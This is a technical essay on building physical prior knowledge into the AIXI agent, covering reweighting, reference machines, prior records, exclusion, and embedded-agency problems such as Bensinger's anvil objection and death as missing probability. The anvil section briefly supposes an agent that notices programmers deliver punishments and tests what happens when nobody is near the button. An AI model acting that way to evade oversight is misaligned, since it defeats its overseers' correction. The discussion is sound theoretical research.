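Rathmanner and Hutter express the same idea with conditional complexity. If y is the library, an environment ν gets the weight 2^(−K(ν|y)) instead of 2^(−K(ν)). They recommend this when y is a partial hypothesis, such as a set of laws that the agent still has to complete. A program can always ignore y, so no environment gets less weight than before, up to a constant factor. But an environment's share of the total weight can still fall. For example, an environment in which balls vanish doesn't use the library, so its weight stays the same while the weights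 of environments that do use it increase.

### Starting with a record

If the knowledge consists of past observations, Rathmanner and Hutter recommend putting the record y in front of the new data x and predicting with

ξ(yx)/ξ(y).

The weights stay the same, and the agent updates on y before its first action. An agent that has been learning since it was first switched on does this automatically, because its history already contains everything it has observed.

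For example, take a mixture of two environments. In "persist", with weight 1/8, a ball that rolls behind the screen always comes out again. In "flicker", with weight 1/4, it comes out half of the time. In the record, ten balls roll behind the screen and all of them come out. "Persist" gives this a probability of 1 and "flicker" gives it 2^(−10). Multiplying these by the weights gives 1/8 for "persist" and 1/4096 for "flicker", so "persist" goes from half as probable as "flicker" before the record to 512 times as probable after it.

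A designer without recordings can invent some. Solomonoff interprets Laplace's rule, (s + 1)/(n + 2), as an ordinary frequency after adding one imaginary occurrence of each symbol to the data. Other imaginary data give other priors. With nine imaginary balls that come out and one that does not, the first prediction is 9/10 instead of 1/2. The designer could also run the simulator ρ to produce a long record, but the agent would then learn the simulator's mistakes too, such as that the lens never gets dusty.

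Rathmanner and Hutter consider this procedure and the conditional weights nearly equivalent in theory. To see why, suppose y is the text of the physics library. Any program that prints y and then x needs about K(y) bits for the first part, whatever it predicts afterwards. This multiplies the weights of all such programs by about the same factor, and dividing by ξ(y) removes it. A program that needs the library for x can reuse the copy it already contains.

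They add that a long record makes the choice of reference machine less important. In the extreme case, y could contain all scientific knowledge. Nobody would then need to translate that knowledge into code, but the agent would have to work out how sentences about gravity relate to the pixels from its camera.

It matters where the record y ends, because the mixture includes environments that behave normally for exactly the length of y and then change. A program for such an environment has to encode when the change happens, which takes fewer bits if the length is a round number. Rathmanner and Hutter note that a run of identical symbols is more likely to end after 1,000,000 symbols than after 982,093, although both probabilities are almost negligible.

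The actions in the record can cause a bigger problem. Suppose the human operator who made the recording could see behind the screen and reached only when the ball was there, so every reach succeeded. After ten reaches, the hypothesis "the ball is always there" has assigned the data probability 1, and "the ball is there half of the time" has assigned it probability 2^(−10). AIXI's environments treat actions as inputs and assign them no probability, so the agent will take the operator's good timing as evidence about the ball and expect reaching to work every time. To avoid this, the operator should act only on information that the record also contains.

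### Excluding what breaks the laws

The last procedure gives zero weight to every environment in which an object vanishes, jumps or passes through another. Solomonoff calls restricting the set of models the most common way to insert prior information. This restriction corresponds to q = 0 in the reweighting formula, with ρ as an average over all the permitted environments. The lemma does not cover this case, and the resulting mixture is no longer universal.

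If the prior excludes an environment ν by giving it zero weight, no evidence can restore it. Bayes' rule multiplies that weight by ν(x)/ξ(x), so it stays zero however well ν predicted the data x.

Suppose the robot's "balls" are really soap bubbles, which always burst behind the screen. The main hypothesis is that they persist but the camera misses them in 1% of looks. The rival hypothesis, "burst", predicts an empty space every time. A new bubble goes behind the screen before each look, and the robot never finds one.

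| Initial weight of "burst" | Empty looks until "burst" is more probable |
|---|---|
| 2^(−50) | 8 |
| 2^(−1000) | 151 |
| 0 | never |

In the table, the main hypothesis starts with a weight close to 1. A very small weight only delays the agent, but with a weight of zero, the agent will still blame the camera after looking a million times and seeing nothing.

If the permitted hypotheses include no noise, they all give the first empty look a probability of zero, so ξ(x) = 0 and Bayes' rule divides by zero. Sterkenburg explains that a predictor that rules out what happened is harmless in a mixture over all computable predictors, because it drops out and others always remain. If some hypotheses were excluded from the start, there may be none left.

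It is also unclear which environments to exclude. Intuitive physics is about objects, but an environment specifies only percepts. The counter in the four-program example contains no ball, so we can't say whether its ball persists. Even when a program represents objects, no algorithm can determine in general whether it will ever delete one, for the same reason that none can determine whether a program will halt. In practice, the designer would have to list the permitted environments instead, such as all the settings of one physics engine.

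Intuitive physics also has exceptions. Ice melts, shadows pass through each other, and a television in view of the camera can show anything. A designer who excludes every environment that produces such images therefore rules out the real world.

### What each procedure requires of the designer

| Procedure | What the designer has to supply | If the knowledge is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | A complete simulator and a probability for it | The other environments take over |
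| Changing the machine | A library of laws and the lengths of its codes | Programs that don't call the library take over |
| Starting with a record | Data in the robot's own format | New data gradually outweigh the record |
| Excluding | A list of all permitted environments | The agent cannot recover |

In the reweighting procedure, the probability q' is the weight of the whole simulator, including its assumptions about the lamp, the lens and the reward. The probability that all its assumptions are right can't be higher than the probability of the least certain one, and is usually much lower. A designer who is 99% sure that objects persist can therefore easily overestimate q' by setting it to 0.99.

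With a new reference machine, the designer sets the probability of the laws indirectly, through the lengths of the codes. A 10-bit code for the library multiplies a program's prior weight by 1/1024 each time the program calls it. Solomonoff considers this method the most general because changes to a programming language can express any prior distribution. The resulting prior is harder to check, though, because a reviewer has to calculate what the codes imply about balls and screens.

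A record requires no theory from the designer. Somebody who could not write down the laws of motion can still film a rolling ball.

### From laws to sensor data

In the example, the laws take up only 600 of the simulator's 2,000 bits. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, explains why the other 1,400 bits matter. He divides a theory of the world into one program that generates the universe and another that extracts what a particular observer sees. Among the pairs that fit the observations, he prefers the one with the smallest total length.

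He illustrates this with the binary numbers written in a row: 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on. A short program can print this string, which contains a complete recording of our universe somewhere in it. To predict anything with it, one has to know where the recording starts, and specifying that position takes about as many bits as the recording itself.

Scoring a model by the combined length of its laws and the program that derives observations from them can favour worse laws. Hutter gives the example of the planets. Their motion is simpler with the Sun at the centre, but astronomers' tables list positions as seen from the Earth, so the second program has to convert the coordinates. If the Sun-centred and Earth-centred models both fit the tables perfectly, the Sun-centred one scores better only if its laws save more bits than the conversion adds.

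The robot faces the same trade-off. A rival to ρ could model the ball as a flat disc that slides across the image and disappears at the edge of a rectangle. Suppose its laws take 900 bits, because they need special rules for edges, and linking them to the pixels takes another 500. The Solomonoff prior then gives this 1,400-bit disc model 2^600 times the weight of ρ. On the machine V, with the physics library, ρ has 1,411 bits and the disc model has 1,401. The disc model still has about a thousand times the weight of ρ, even though the physical laws now take almost no bits. The agent will start to prefer ρ when the two predict different images, for instance after somebody moves the camera.

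Hutter also estimates how long the two parts are for the real universe. He guesses that a simple program for all known physics would take about 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, and that the shortest one might take a tenth of that. He estimates that locating an observer takes far fewer bits, about 75 for the star, 3 for the planet and 33 for the person.

However, the 111 bits cover only the observer's location. Hutter lists perception and random noise as further parts of a complete theory but leaves both out of this estimate. For a robot, perception includes the optics of the lens and the camera's pixel format.

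For intuitive physics, the link is likely to be longer than the laws, because the laws of solid objects don't generate the table, the lamp or the robot. Somebody has to describe the scene, or the agent has to learn it. A program for the whole universe would also generate these objects, at least if one ignores random events, so the link would only have to find them.

The laws also don't predict most of the image, such as the grain of the wood or the view through a window. When comparing two theories, Hutter leaves out data that neither predicts. A designer who reweights cannot do this, because ρ has to give the probability of the entire percept. One solution is to use the simulator for the probability of the ball's path, and a universal mixture that takes this path as an extra input for the probability of everything else. The product of the two is a lower semicomputable environment, so the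 mixing lemma applies to it.

A recording from the robot's own camera is already in the right format, so the agent can use it to learn both the physical laws and how they relate to the camera data. The designer can also combine the recording with a physics library. The library shortens every program that models solid objects by 589 bits, and an hour of video then helps the agent find which of those programs has the right sensor model.

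## How to tell whether the result is still AIXI

Suppose a designer has given the robot a physics prior, whether by reweighting, a new machine, a record or exclusion, and now calls it AIXI with a knowledge of physics. Whether that is correct depends on what "AIXI" means. Researchers use the name for three different things:

| What "AIXI" refers to | What this leaves open |
|---|---|
| The best policy for one particular reference machine | Ties between equally good actions |
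| Any agent that maximises expected reward under some universal mixture | The weights |
| Any Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward | The weights and the list of environments |

### Who uses the name for what

In 2012 Hutter called AIXI "completely and essentially uniquely defined", in contrast to Bayesian statistics, which leaves the choice of prior open. His one-line formula determines every action apart from ties, but only after someone has chosen the possible actions and percepts, the lifetime, and the reference machine U, which he says can be "any reasonable U". Troiani and Murfet also start from a fixed machine, although they mention "AIξ" as another spelling of AIXI.

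Fixing the machine is not quite enough to determine the prior. Leike and Hutter point out that one machine gives two universal mixtures, one from feeding it coin flips and one from the weights 2^(−K(ν)), and that these are "equivalent, but not necessarily equal". The difference can change what the agent does. In the two-step decision with the ball and the button, suppose "persist" has two programs of four bits each. Coin flips produce one or the other with probability 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8, and with that weight the agent reaches behind the screen. The formula 2^(−K(ν)) counts only one shortest program, so "persist" gets a weight of 1/16 and the agent presses the button.

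Leike and Hutter define AIXI as a policy that is optimal in a universal mixture, whatever the weights. They title one of their results "Some AIXIs are Stupid", and the plural implies that there is more than one AIXI. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence" that depends on the choice of machine. Later papers follow this usage. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) requires only a universal mixture with lower semicomputable weights. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes the weights 2^(−K(ν)) as merely conventional.

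Researchers also use the name AIXI for agents without a universal mixture. Hutter's 2012 article reports that AIXI learned to play Pac-Man, but the player was MC-AIXI-CTW, a program that mixes over a much smaller class of models. Meulemans and colleagues list other related agents, such as Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future behaviour and improves on it one step at a time. The precise name for a Bayesian agent that maximises reward under an arbitrary mixture is AIξ.

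Defining AIXI by universal mixtures is useful here because it lets a designer change the prior as long as the result is still a universal mixture. If AIXI were defined as the policy for one particular machine, almost any change to the weights would produce a different agent, while counting every AIξ as AIXI would include even an agent whose prior gives zero probability to soap bubbles.

### Why weights and machines are interchangeable

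This definition lets a designer pick the weights by hand, whereas the original idea was to weight programs by their length. Wood and colleagues proved that, for sequence prediction, both approaches give the same set of priors. Every Solomonoff prior is a universal mixture, and every universal mixture is the Solomonoff prior of some reference machine. Before 2011, the literature contained only the weaker result that each kind of prior gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other kind gives it.

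To get from a machine to weights, sort its programs by their opening code. Every program that prints anything starts with the code cᵢ of some monotone machine Tᵢ, and the rest is input for Tᵢ. Coin flips spell out cᵢ with probability 2^(−ℓ(cᵢ)), and from then on the universal machine behaves like Tᵢ on fresh coin flips. So

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(cᵢ)) νᵢ(x), summed over all i,

where νᵢ(x) is the probability that Tᵢ, fed with coin flips, prints output beginning with x. The machines Tᵢ together produce every lower semicomputable semimeasure, so none is missing from the sum. The weights are positive, and they add up to at most 1 because no code is the beginning of another. M is therefore a universal mixture. (The empty string is an exception throughout, since M always gives it probability 1 and a universal mixture never does.)

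To get from weights to a machine, one hands out additional codes as the estimates of the weights rise. With three hypotheses, this works as follows:

| What happens | New code | Unused codes begin with |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate for "persist" reaches 1/4 | 00 | 01 or 1 |
| The estimate for "vanish" reaches 1/8 | 010 | 011 or 1 |
| The estimate for "persist" rises to 3/8 | 011 | 1 |
| The estimate for "flicker" reaches 1/4 | 10 | 11 |

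If the input begins with 00 or 011, the machine runs "persist" on the rest. Coin flips begin this way with probability 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, which is the required weight.

To avoid running out of codes, the machine always cuts the new code from the smallest unused block that is large enough. The unused blocks then always have different sizes. Suppose a hypothesis needs another 1/8 and every unused block is smaller. The unused blocks can only have sizes 1/16, 1/32, 1/64 and so on, at most one of each, and any finite number of these add up to less than 1/8. The weights handed out so far, plus the new 1/8, would then exceed 1, which the definition of a universal mixture rules out.

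The machine gives each code a fixed length, so its weight is computable even if the total weight of "persist" is not. One can list "persist" twice, with weights 1/4 and 1/8. Sterkenburg can therefore state the theorem with only computable weights and treat choosing a machine and choosing the weights as the same choice.

A designer can write a physics library into the machine or pick the weights by hand. Choosing a machine also chooses the weights, and vice versa, so neither method is closer to the original AIXI.

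### From sequences to environments

Wood and colleagues proved their theorem for binary sequences, but AIXI's environments also take actions as input. Leike and Hutter refer to this proof when they say that the two constructions are equivalent but not necessarily equal. Wyeth and Hutter likewise equate the two for environments only up to a constant factor. Both statements compare two mixtures made from the same machine, so they don't contradict the theorem, which allows a different machine for each mixture. They also don't extend the theorem to environments.

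Letting coin flips choose the actions turns an environment into a distribution over sequences of actions and percepts. To recover the environment, one divides the probability of each percept and everything before it by the probability of everything before it. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this recovery seems to fail for lower semicomputable distributions, because a ratio of two quantities that can be approximated from below may not itself be approximable from below.

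The direct route, giving every machine an extra tape for the actions and repeating the proof, looks better. Assigning codes does not involve the actions, so it only remains to show that every lower semicomputable environment has such a machine.

A designer doesn't need the full theorem, because the definition of AIXI refers to the weights of environments, not to machines. A designer who starts from a machine needs only the easy half, which obtains the weights by grouping programs according to their opening codes.

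### The test

An agent is AIXI if it meets three conditions:

1. Every lower semicomputable environment has a positive weight.
2. The weights are lower semicomputable and add up to at most 1.
3. The agent always takes an action with the highest expected reward under the resulting mixture.

A designer can violate the second condition without noticing. Suppose she starts from computable weights and halves the weight of every program that ever deletes an object. To approximate these weights from below, she would have to start with the lower value and raise it after establishing that the program never deletes anything, which she can't do by running the program, however long it runs. A bonus for calling the physics library does satisfy the condition. She can start every program at half weight and restore the other half as soon as the program calls the library, because a finite run reveals the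 call.

Definitions of a universal prior differ on whether it must be lower semicomputable. Leike and Hutter require only that the weights be positive everywhere and add up to at most 1. They treat lower semicomputability as an extra assumption, which their mixing lemma needs. Wood and colleagues and Meulemans and colleagues include it in the definition. The limit of 1 matters less, because multiplying all weights by the same number changes no prediction.

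The third condition concerns the agent, not the prior. If the robot reaches behind the screen at random in one step out of a hundred, it is not AIXI, however good its mixture is. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* relaxes this condition by allowing any continuous utility function of the history in place of the sum of rewards. Continuity means, roughly, that events in the far future make little difference. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, an agent might get utility 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t, and 0 if it never presses it. It would then always do better by waiting one more step, but would get nothing if it waited forever.

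### Reweighting and new machines

Reweighting passes because of the mixing lemma, as long as the old mixture ξ keeps a positive share q.

The machine V with the physics library passes too. Each old program becomes only one bit longer, so every environment keeps at least half its old weight.

Other machines with built-in physics can fail to be universal. Under the definition used by Wood and colleagues, a universal machine must have, for every monotone machine, a code after which it prints exactly what that machine prints. Suppose a designer's reference machine is a physics engine that takes descriptions of scenes as programs and outputs camera images. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed in 1982 that idealised colliding billiard balls can carry out any computation, so the engine may be able to compute the digits of π, but its images will only show billiard balls. It assigns zero probability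 to a television picture, so using it as the reference machine amounts to exclusion.

### A record in front of the data

An agent that starts with a record y seems to fail the first condition. After ten frames with the ball in view, every environment that contradicts the record has zero weight, including the one in which the ball blinks from the start.

To see why the agent passes anyway, consider the function ξ(yx), with y fixed and x as the new data:

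ξ(yx) = Σ w(ν) ν(yx), summed over all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν.

For each ν, the function ν(yx) is a lower semicomputable semimeasure in x that describes how ν continues after the record. The sum is therefore a mixture of these continuations with the old weights w(ν), which are positive, lower semicomputable and add up to at most 1.

Every lower semicomputable semimeasure μ remains a possible continuation after y. To see this, let μ' be the hypothesis that first prints y and then behaves like μ, so that μ'(yx) = μ(x). A program for μ' only needs a copy of y and a program for μ, so μ' is lower semicomputable and has a positive weight in ξ. Its continuation after y is μ. Hence ξ(yx) is a universal mixture of the possible futures. For example, y rules out the hypothesis that the ball has always blinked, but still allows the ball to stay in view for ten frames and then start to blink.

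The same argument works with actions. The record then consists of actions and percepts, and μ' prints the recorded percepts regardless of the actions and then behaves like μ.

The agent's predictions are ξ(yx)/ξ(y), and after this division the weights may no longer be lower semicomputable. This has no effect on the agent's choices, because ξ(y) is the same number for every action. Take the record in which the ball came out ten times out of ten, which left "persist" with 1/8 and "flicker" with 1/4096. For a single remaining step, let reaching pay 1 if the ball is there, which "flicker" makes true half of the time, and let the button pay 0.4:

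| Action | Before dividing by ξ(y) | After dividing |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 1/8 · 1 + 1/4096 · 1/2 ≈ 0.1251 | ≈ 0.999 |
| Press | (1/8 + 1/4096) · 0.4 ≈ 0.0501 | 0.4 |

Division multiplies both rows by about 8, and reaching is better either way.

The agent even remains AIXI for the original reference machine, because AIXI's policy has to be optimal after every history, including those in which somebody else chose the actions, such as y. The designer only has to make sure that the record is shorter than the agent's lifetime. At 25 frames per second, an hour of video takes 90,000 steps, so an agent with a lifetime of 50,000 steps, counted from the start of the record, would be indifferent to everything that happened afterwards.

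### Exclusion

Exclusion fails the first condition, but a zero in the list of weights does not prove this by itself, because different lists can produce the same mixture. Suppose the designer removes only the environment "burst", in which the bubble always bursts behind the screen. The list still contains an environment that flips a coin at the start and behaves like "burst" on heads and like "persist" on tails. If this environment has weight w, the designer can replace it with "burst" and "persist", each with an additional weight of w/2, without changing any probability. The new list gives "burst" a positive weight, so the mixture is still universal.

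A real exclusion also removes this coin flip and every other hypothesis that gives an object any chance of vanishing. The result is then not universal, which can be proved by dominance. If the camera misses the bubble in at most 1% of looks, the permitted hypotheses give n empty looks a probability of at most 1/100ⁿ, while "burst" gives them a probability of 1. For any positive weight on "burst", the probability under the permitted hypotheses falls below that weight after enough looks, however those hypotheses are weighted. The agent is therefore an AIξ and not AIXI. If the designer adds ξ to the mixture with a weight of 2^(−50), the new mixture passes the dominance test.

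Whether the agent is still AIXI depends on how it is specified. Observing its behavior cannot settle the question, because nearly any policy is AIXI's policy for some universal mixture.

The "joint AIXI" that Wyeth and Hutter study fails the dominance test, despite its name. It applies a universal mixture for sequences to the whole history, including its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter test it on an environment that returns each action as the next percept. An ordinary universal mixture over environments always assigns the correct percepts a probability at least as large as this environment's prior weight. For joint AIXI, that probability goes to zero along some sequence of actions, even though its mixture is universal for sequences.

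### A prior that is certain of the next bit

A universal mixture must dominate every hypothesis, but a prior that does so is not necessarily a universal mixture. Wood and colleagues show this by changing any universal mixture δ so that the first bit is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, and every longer string gets half the probability it had under δ.

The new prior is lower semicomputable. It still dominates every hypothesis, because halving a probability only halves the constant. But it is certain that at least one bit will come, and a universal mixture never is. One of the hypotheses in a universal mixture is that nothing comes at all, and since it has a positive weight, the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. (The new prior makes up for its certainty at the next step, where it loses at least half of its probability.)

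A universal mixture has such a gap after every string, because for any program that prints a string of n bits and continues, another program runs it and stops after n bits. The instruction to stop takes about K(n) bits. If that is 20 bits for n = 1,000, the mixture gives a probability of at least about one in a million to the output ending after those 1,000 bits.

Solomonoff's rescaling fails the test because it leaves no gap anywhere. The rescaled prior also violates the computability condition because it is only limit-computable, as Sterkenburg notes.

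The failure hardly matters for prediction, because convergence requires only dominance. Wood and colleagues leave open whether the additional properties of universal mixtures have any benefit. But the failure can matter a great deal for an agent. Suppose AIXI is at its last step, and every program that still has weight predicts a reward of 0.5 for reaching. If the agent presses the button instead, programs with half of the weight predict a reward of 0.8, and the others stop. AIXI values the button at 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.4, so it reaches. An agent with rescaled predictions values the button at 0.8 and presses it, because rescaling has removed the possibility that the button switches the robot off.

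### Whether the choice of prior is a defect

By this test, AIXI with a physics prior is still AIXI. Some researchers would nonetheless consider it a step backwards, because they value the theory for having almost nothing to adjust. Wyeth and Hutter say AIXI is intended to be a "nearly parameterfree" gold standard. Hutter stresses in a 2012 article that one agent learned several games "without providing any domain knowledge". *From AGI to ASI* places "Universal AI" at the end of a scale that runs through human-level AI and superintelligence, and a single endpoint suggests a single agent.

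Solomonoff took the opposite view, arguing in 2009 that prediction requires prior information, though not data, and that this information belongs in the reference machine. He accepted that this makes the predictions subjective, as they are in all Bayesian methods. A person who wants objectivity can use a standard machine, but will predict less accurately.

The two sides have different uses in mind. A physics library would spoil an experiment on how much a robot can learn without help, because nobody could tell whether the robot had learned that balls persist or started with that knowledge. If the robot just has to fetch a ball, leaving the library out only wastes time. Hutter expects AIXI to learn better than "any other unbiased agent", but this doesn't rule out that an agent with the right bias could do better on its own task.

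The claim that there is nothing to adjust is the weaker of the two positions, because there are infinitely many reference machines to choose from and attempts to single out a natural one have not succeeded. Sterkenburg explains why the usual reply, that switching machines changes complexities only by a constant, guarantees little. The difference per symbol between two fixed machines shrinks to zero as the data grow, but for any given data one can find two machines whose complexities differ by as much as one likes. The second case applies to a robot with 1,000 frames of video, because its data are already given.

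The machine determines the prior, so leaving physics out of it is as much a choice of prior as putting it in. A designer who writes "AIXI" without naming the machine has not specified an agent, whether or not the machine includes a physics library. A description that names the machine V and gives its code lengths, the discount function and the percept format is complete except for how the agent breaks ties between equally valued actions, and somebody else can check it.

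## Knowledge about the agent itself

The robot is a solid object too. Its arm is already on the simulator's list, and a designer could add the computer that runs the agent. A magnet can erase that computer's memory, and a heavy falling object can break it. A physics prior should cover such facts, but the form of AIXI's hypotheses makes some of them hard to state.

### Actions come from outside

An environment model takes the agent's actions as input and does not describe how the agent chose them. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) contrasts such models with joint models, which describe the agent and its environment together and need no outside input.

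AIXI's planning formula also places the agent outside the world. The formula takes the maximum over actions at every future step, so the agent assumes it will always remember its full history and choose the best action. Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind and body, and mention the common comparison with a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can alter how the player's mind works.

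AIXI cannot fix this by simulating itself. Its policy is uncomputable, so no program in the mixture contains an exact copy of it. Computable agents have a similar problem. As Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019), an agent that modelled its world in every detail would need a model of itself as big as the whole agent.

### The anvil

Rob Bensinger turned this into an objection to AIXI. He imagines someone running AIXI on a machine with unlimited computing power and rewarding it for scientific exploration. AIXI is left to design its own experiments, and it drops an anvil on its own hardware to see what happens.

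He argues that AIXI will give more weight to programs that continue with ordinary percepts after the anvil lands than to programs that stop, because the programs that stop are longer. AIXI gives the most weight to the shortest programs that fit its experience, and in that experience one percept has always followed another. A program that stops when the anvil lands needs an additional rule, and nothing in the agent's history supports that rule because the agent has never been destroyed.

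In *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue with a fictional defender of the theory, Bensinger adds that watching others die would not teach AIXI that it can die. A person who sees an anvil kill someone else concludes that an anvil would kill them too. AIXI can predict what the anvil does to other brains and machines, but it has no hypothesis in which it is one of them.

The defender suggests lowering the reward whenever the agent lifts the anvil. Bensinger replies that this only works for dangers that give some warning. A robot that rescues climbers has to work near cliffs, where a single wrong step is fatal. The agent would also notice that the programmers deliver the punishments, and would have a reason to test what happens when nobody is near the button.

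Bensinger also claimed that the standard hypotheses leave out sequences that end. This is wrong for Hutter's AIXI, whose mixture includes programs that stop producing output, but the argument about weights still holds. If the rule for stopping takes 30 bits, a program with the rule starts with about a billionth of the weight of the same program without it. Years without a falling anvil do not change that ratio, because both programs predict the same percepts during that time.

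### The replies

An anonymous AIXI specialist answered that the agent doesn't need a concept of an ending. A black image and the lowest reward, repeated forever, are equivalent to one, and AIXI considers every computable sequence of this kind. Not knowing about anvils is also a problem for any learner that has never encountered one, whether or not it understands its own algorithm.

The specialist also considered changes in the hardware. If a computable environment is modified so that action 1 has the effect of action 2 after step 718, the result is another computable environment, so it is already in the mixture. AIXI would command the left arm, see the right arm move, and learn the new connection.

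In a discussion of his argument, Bensinger accepted that AIXI can consider every physical hypothesis and can simulate human scientists who know that they are physical. He objected that none of its hypotheses represents AIXI as "me", the agent doing the reasoning, so it cannot consider every way that it might be located in the world.

A commenter disagreed and described programs that ignore all of AIXI's actions after a certain point and hand control to a subroutine called AGENT. In such a program, an anvil can damage AGENT, which lowers the rewards. The commenter suggested that AIXI could learn to take these programs seriously the way humans seem to, through innate priors and teaching. Another commenter didn't object to loading true information into the prior, but wasn't convinced that the agent would fail to learn it on its own.

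### What a prior can express about damage

Suppose the simulator ρ includes the camera and the arm in its list of objects, and an anvil flattens the whole robot. If ρ accurately models how objects break, it predicts a black image and a motionless arm without any special rule about death. A program in which the flattened camera keeps delivering pictures would need an extra rule instead. The physics prior can thus reverse the order of the weights in Bensinger's argument.

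It also avoids a problem he raised with another repair, deleting every hypothesis that predicts rewards after signs of imminent death. Nobody could list all the camera images that precede a robot's destruction. A simulator lets the designer state the condition in terms of objects.

The simulator's prediction is wrong if the anvil hits only the computer. In ρ, the arm moves according to the action that comes in from outside, and nothing depends on the computer, so ρ still predicts that the arm will respond to actions after the computer is destroyed. The designer has to add a rule that the arm responds only while the computer is intact. The laws of motion don't imply this rule, and ordinary operation provides no evidence for it, so its weight has to come from the designer or from a record of similar machines breaking.

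Damage that changes the agent's choices is harder to describe. Suppose the robot has two steps left and rewards are not discounted. The ball lies next to a magnet, and reaching for it gives a reward of 0.5, while waiting gives 0.2. In the last step the ball will be somewhere safe, where picking it up gives 1, and pressing a dead button gives 0. "Harmless" is the hypothesis that the magnet does nothing, and "takeover" is the hypothesis that it scrambles the controller, which then presses the dead button.

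| First action | Total reward under "harmless" | Total reward under "takeover" |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 |
| Wait | 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 | 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 |

"Takeover" is an ordinary environment of the kind the commenter describes. After the agent reaches, the environment ignores the agent's input and simulates the scrambled controller. If this environment has probability p, reaching is worth 1.5 − p, so the agent waits whenever p is above 0.3. Reweighting the prior can raise p above that threshold, and the agent is still AIXI.

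AIXI can therefore represent the loss of its future choices as a loss of control. In "takeover", the agent keeps choosing well but its choices have no effect, whereas in reality it would choose badly. This difference does not affect its decision when it faces the magnet, because the predicted rewards are the same.

The translation works only if a program can compute what the altered agent will do. Suppose the magnet erases AIXI's memory but leaves the rest of its ideal machine intact. The machine then follows AIXI's policy from an empty history, which no program can simulate exactly, so a hypothesis can contain only a computable approximation of the altered agent. A real robot's controller is a program, but if the agent considers only programs up to a certain length, its own program may be too long to be one of them.

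Whether the agent can detect a fault also depends on what its history records as an action. The specialist's agent learned about the swapped arms by comparing the commands in its history with what it saw. If the history instead records the movements the robot carried out, the agent cannot make this comparison. AIXI assigns no probability to actions, so a hundred recorded presses of the dead button, none of which it chose, give it no evidence of a fault. It would still plan its next step as if the arm would follow its command.

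### Missing probability as a chance of death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that the mixture already contains an estimate of the agent's death. They define the chance of dying after history h and action a as the probability that no percept follows:

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a), summed over all percepts e.

Since missing probability counts like a reward of 0 for ever, an agent can avoid death without any explicit representation of it.

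The value 0 is fixed, so adding a constant to every reward can change what the agent does. For example, a robot might be able to press a button that gives a reward of 0.4 at every step, or pull an anvil down on itself, which certainly ends its percepts. With rewards between 0 and 1, it presses the button. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the button gives −0.6, the anvil still counts as 0, and the robot pulls it down. With ordinary probabilities, which add up to 1, such a shift never changes what an agent does. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent which knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and seeks it if they are always negative. A designer can prevent the reversal by having the simulator continue after the robot's destruction with an explicit reward, set below every other.

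Survival also changes the agent's beliefs. Suppose that walking under a loose anvil kills the robot one time in ten. The mixture contains this risky environment and a safe one that predicts the same percepts without the deaths. If both start with equal weight, the probability of the risky one falls to 26% after ten safe passes and 0.5% after fifty. Only the agent's death would count as evidence for the risky environment, and the agent can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI's estimate of the danger on its actual path goes to zero as it survives, whatever the true danger.

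A strong prior delays this. If the risky environment starts with 1,000 times the weight of its twin, the twin overtakes it after 66 passes. Only about one robot in a thousand survives that long, so few agents are misled to this degree.

The estimate need not fall for actions that the agent avoids. Martin and colleagues give the example of a cliff where jumping means certain death, next to a path that is always safe. AIXI never jumps, so it never sees anything that distinguishes this environment from an otherwise identical one where jumping is safe, and their relative weights stay the same. Likewise, as long as the robot heeds a designer's warning about the anvil, the environment the warning describes loses no weight relative to an otherwise identical one where the anvil is harmless.

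In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability should be interpreted as a chance of death. They know of no strong argument that it tends to match the real chance. It may only reflect programs that have failed to produce a further prediction, for instance because they are stuck in an endless search. They suggest an alternative reading, in which the missing probability represents total ignorance about what comes next. The agent considers every way of distributing it over the possible continuations, and a cautious agent values each policy by the distribution that is worst for that policy.

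The two readings can lead to different choices. In one example, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time no percept arrives, so that reward and all later ones are missing. The reward at step t has weight 1/2ᵗ.

| Reading of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, worst case | 1 | 4/3 |

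The possible rewards in this example are 1 and 2, so even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. If 0 is a possible reward and none is negative, the worst continuation gives 0, and both readings produce the same values. In AIXI's usual setting, the choice between them therefore makes no difference to behaviour. But the missing probability can't replace physical knowledge, because a program getting stuck is unrelated to anvils unless a designer links the two.

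### Putting the agent into its hypotheses

Bensinger proposed giving probabilities to simple physical universes, together with "bridge hypotheses" about which physical processes in them are the agent's computations and experiences. The agent could then learn that it runs on the computer under the anvil. He left the proposal informal, and his fictional defender points out that it might have worse flaws that nobody can see yet. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed formal versions in 2012. In the most extreme one, the agent is a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe, so anything that overwrites those bits changes the agent. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

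Other researchers have tried to design AIXI-like agents whose hypotheses can include the agents themselves. They use a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. A program could ask whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random, so that the probability is exactly 1/2. Reflective AIXI uses a mixture of environments with access to such an oracle, and these environments can contain other reflective AIXIs. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, but it still assumes unlimited computation, and they find it unclear how reflective AIXI would treat improvements to itself.

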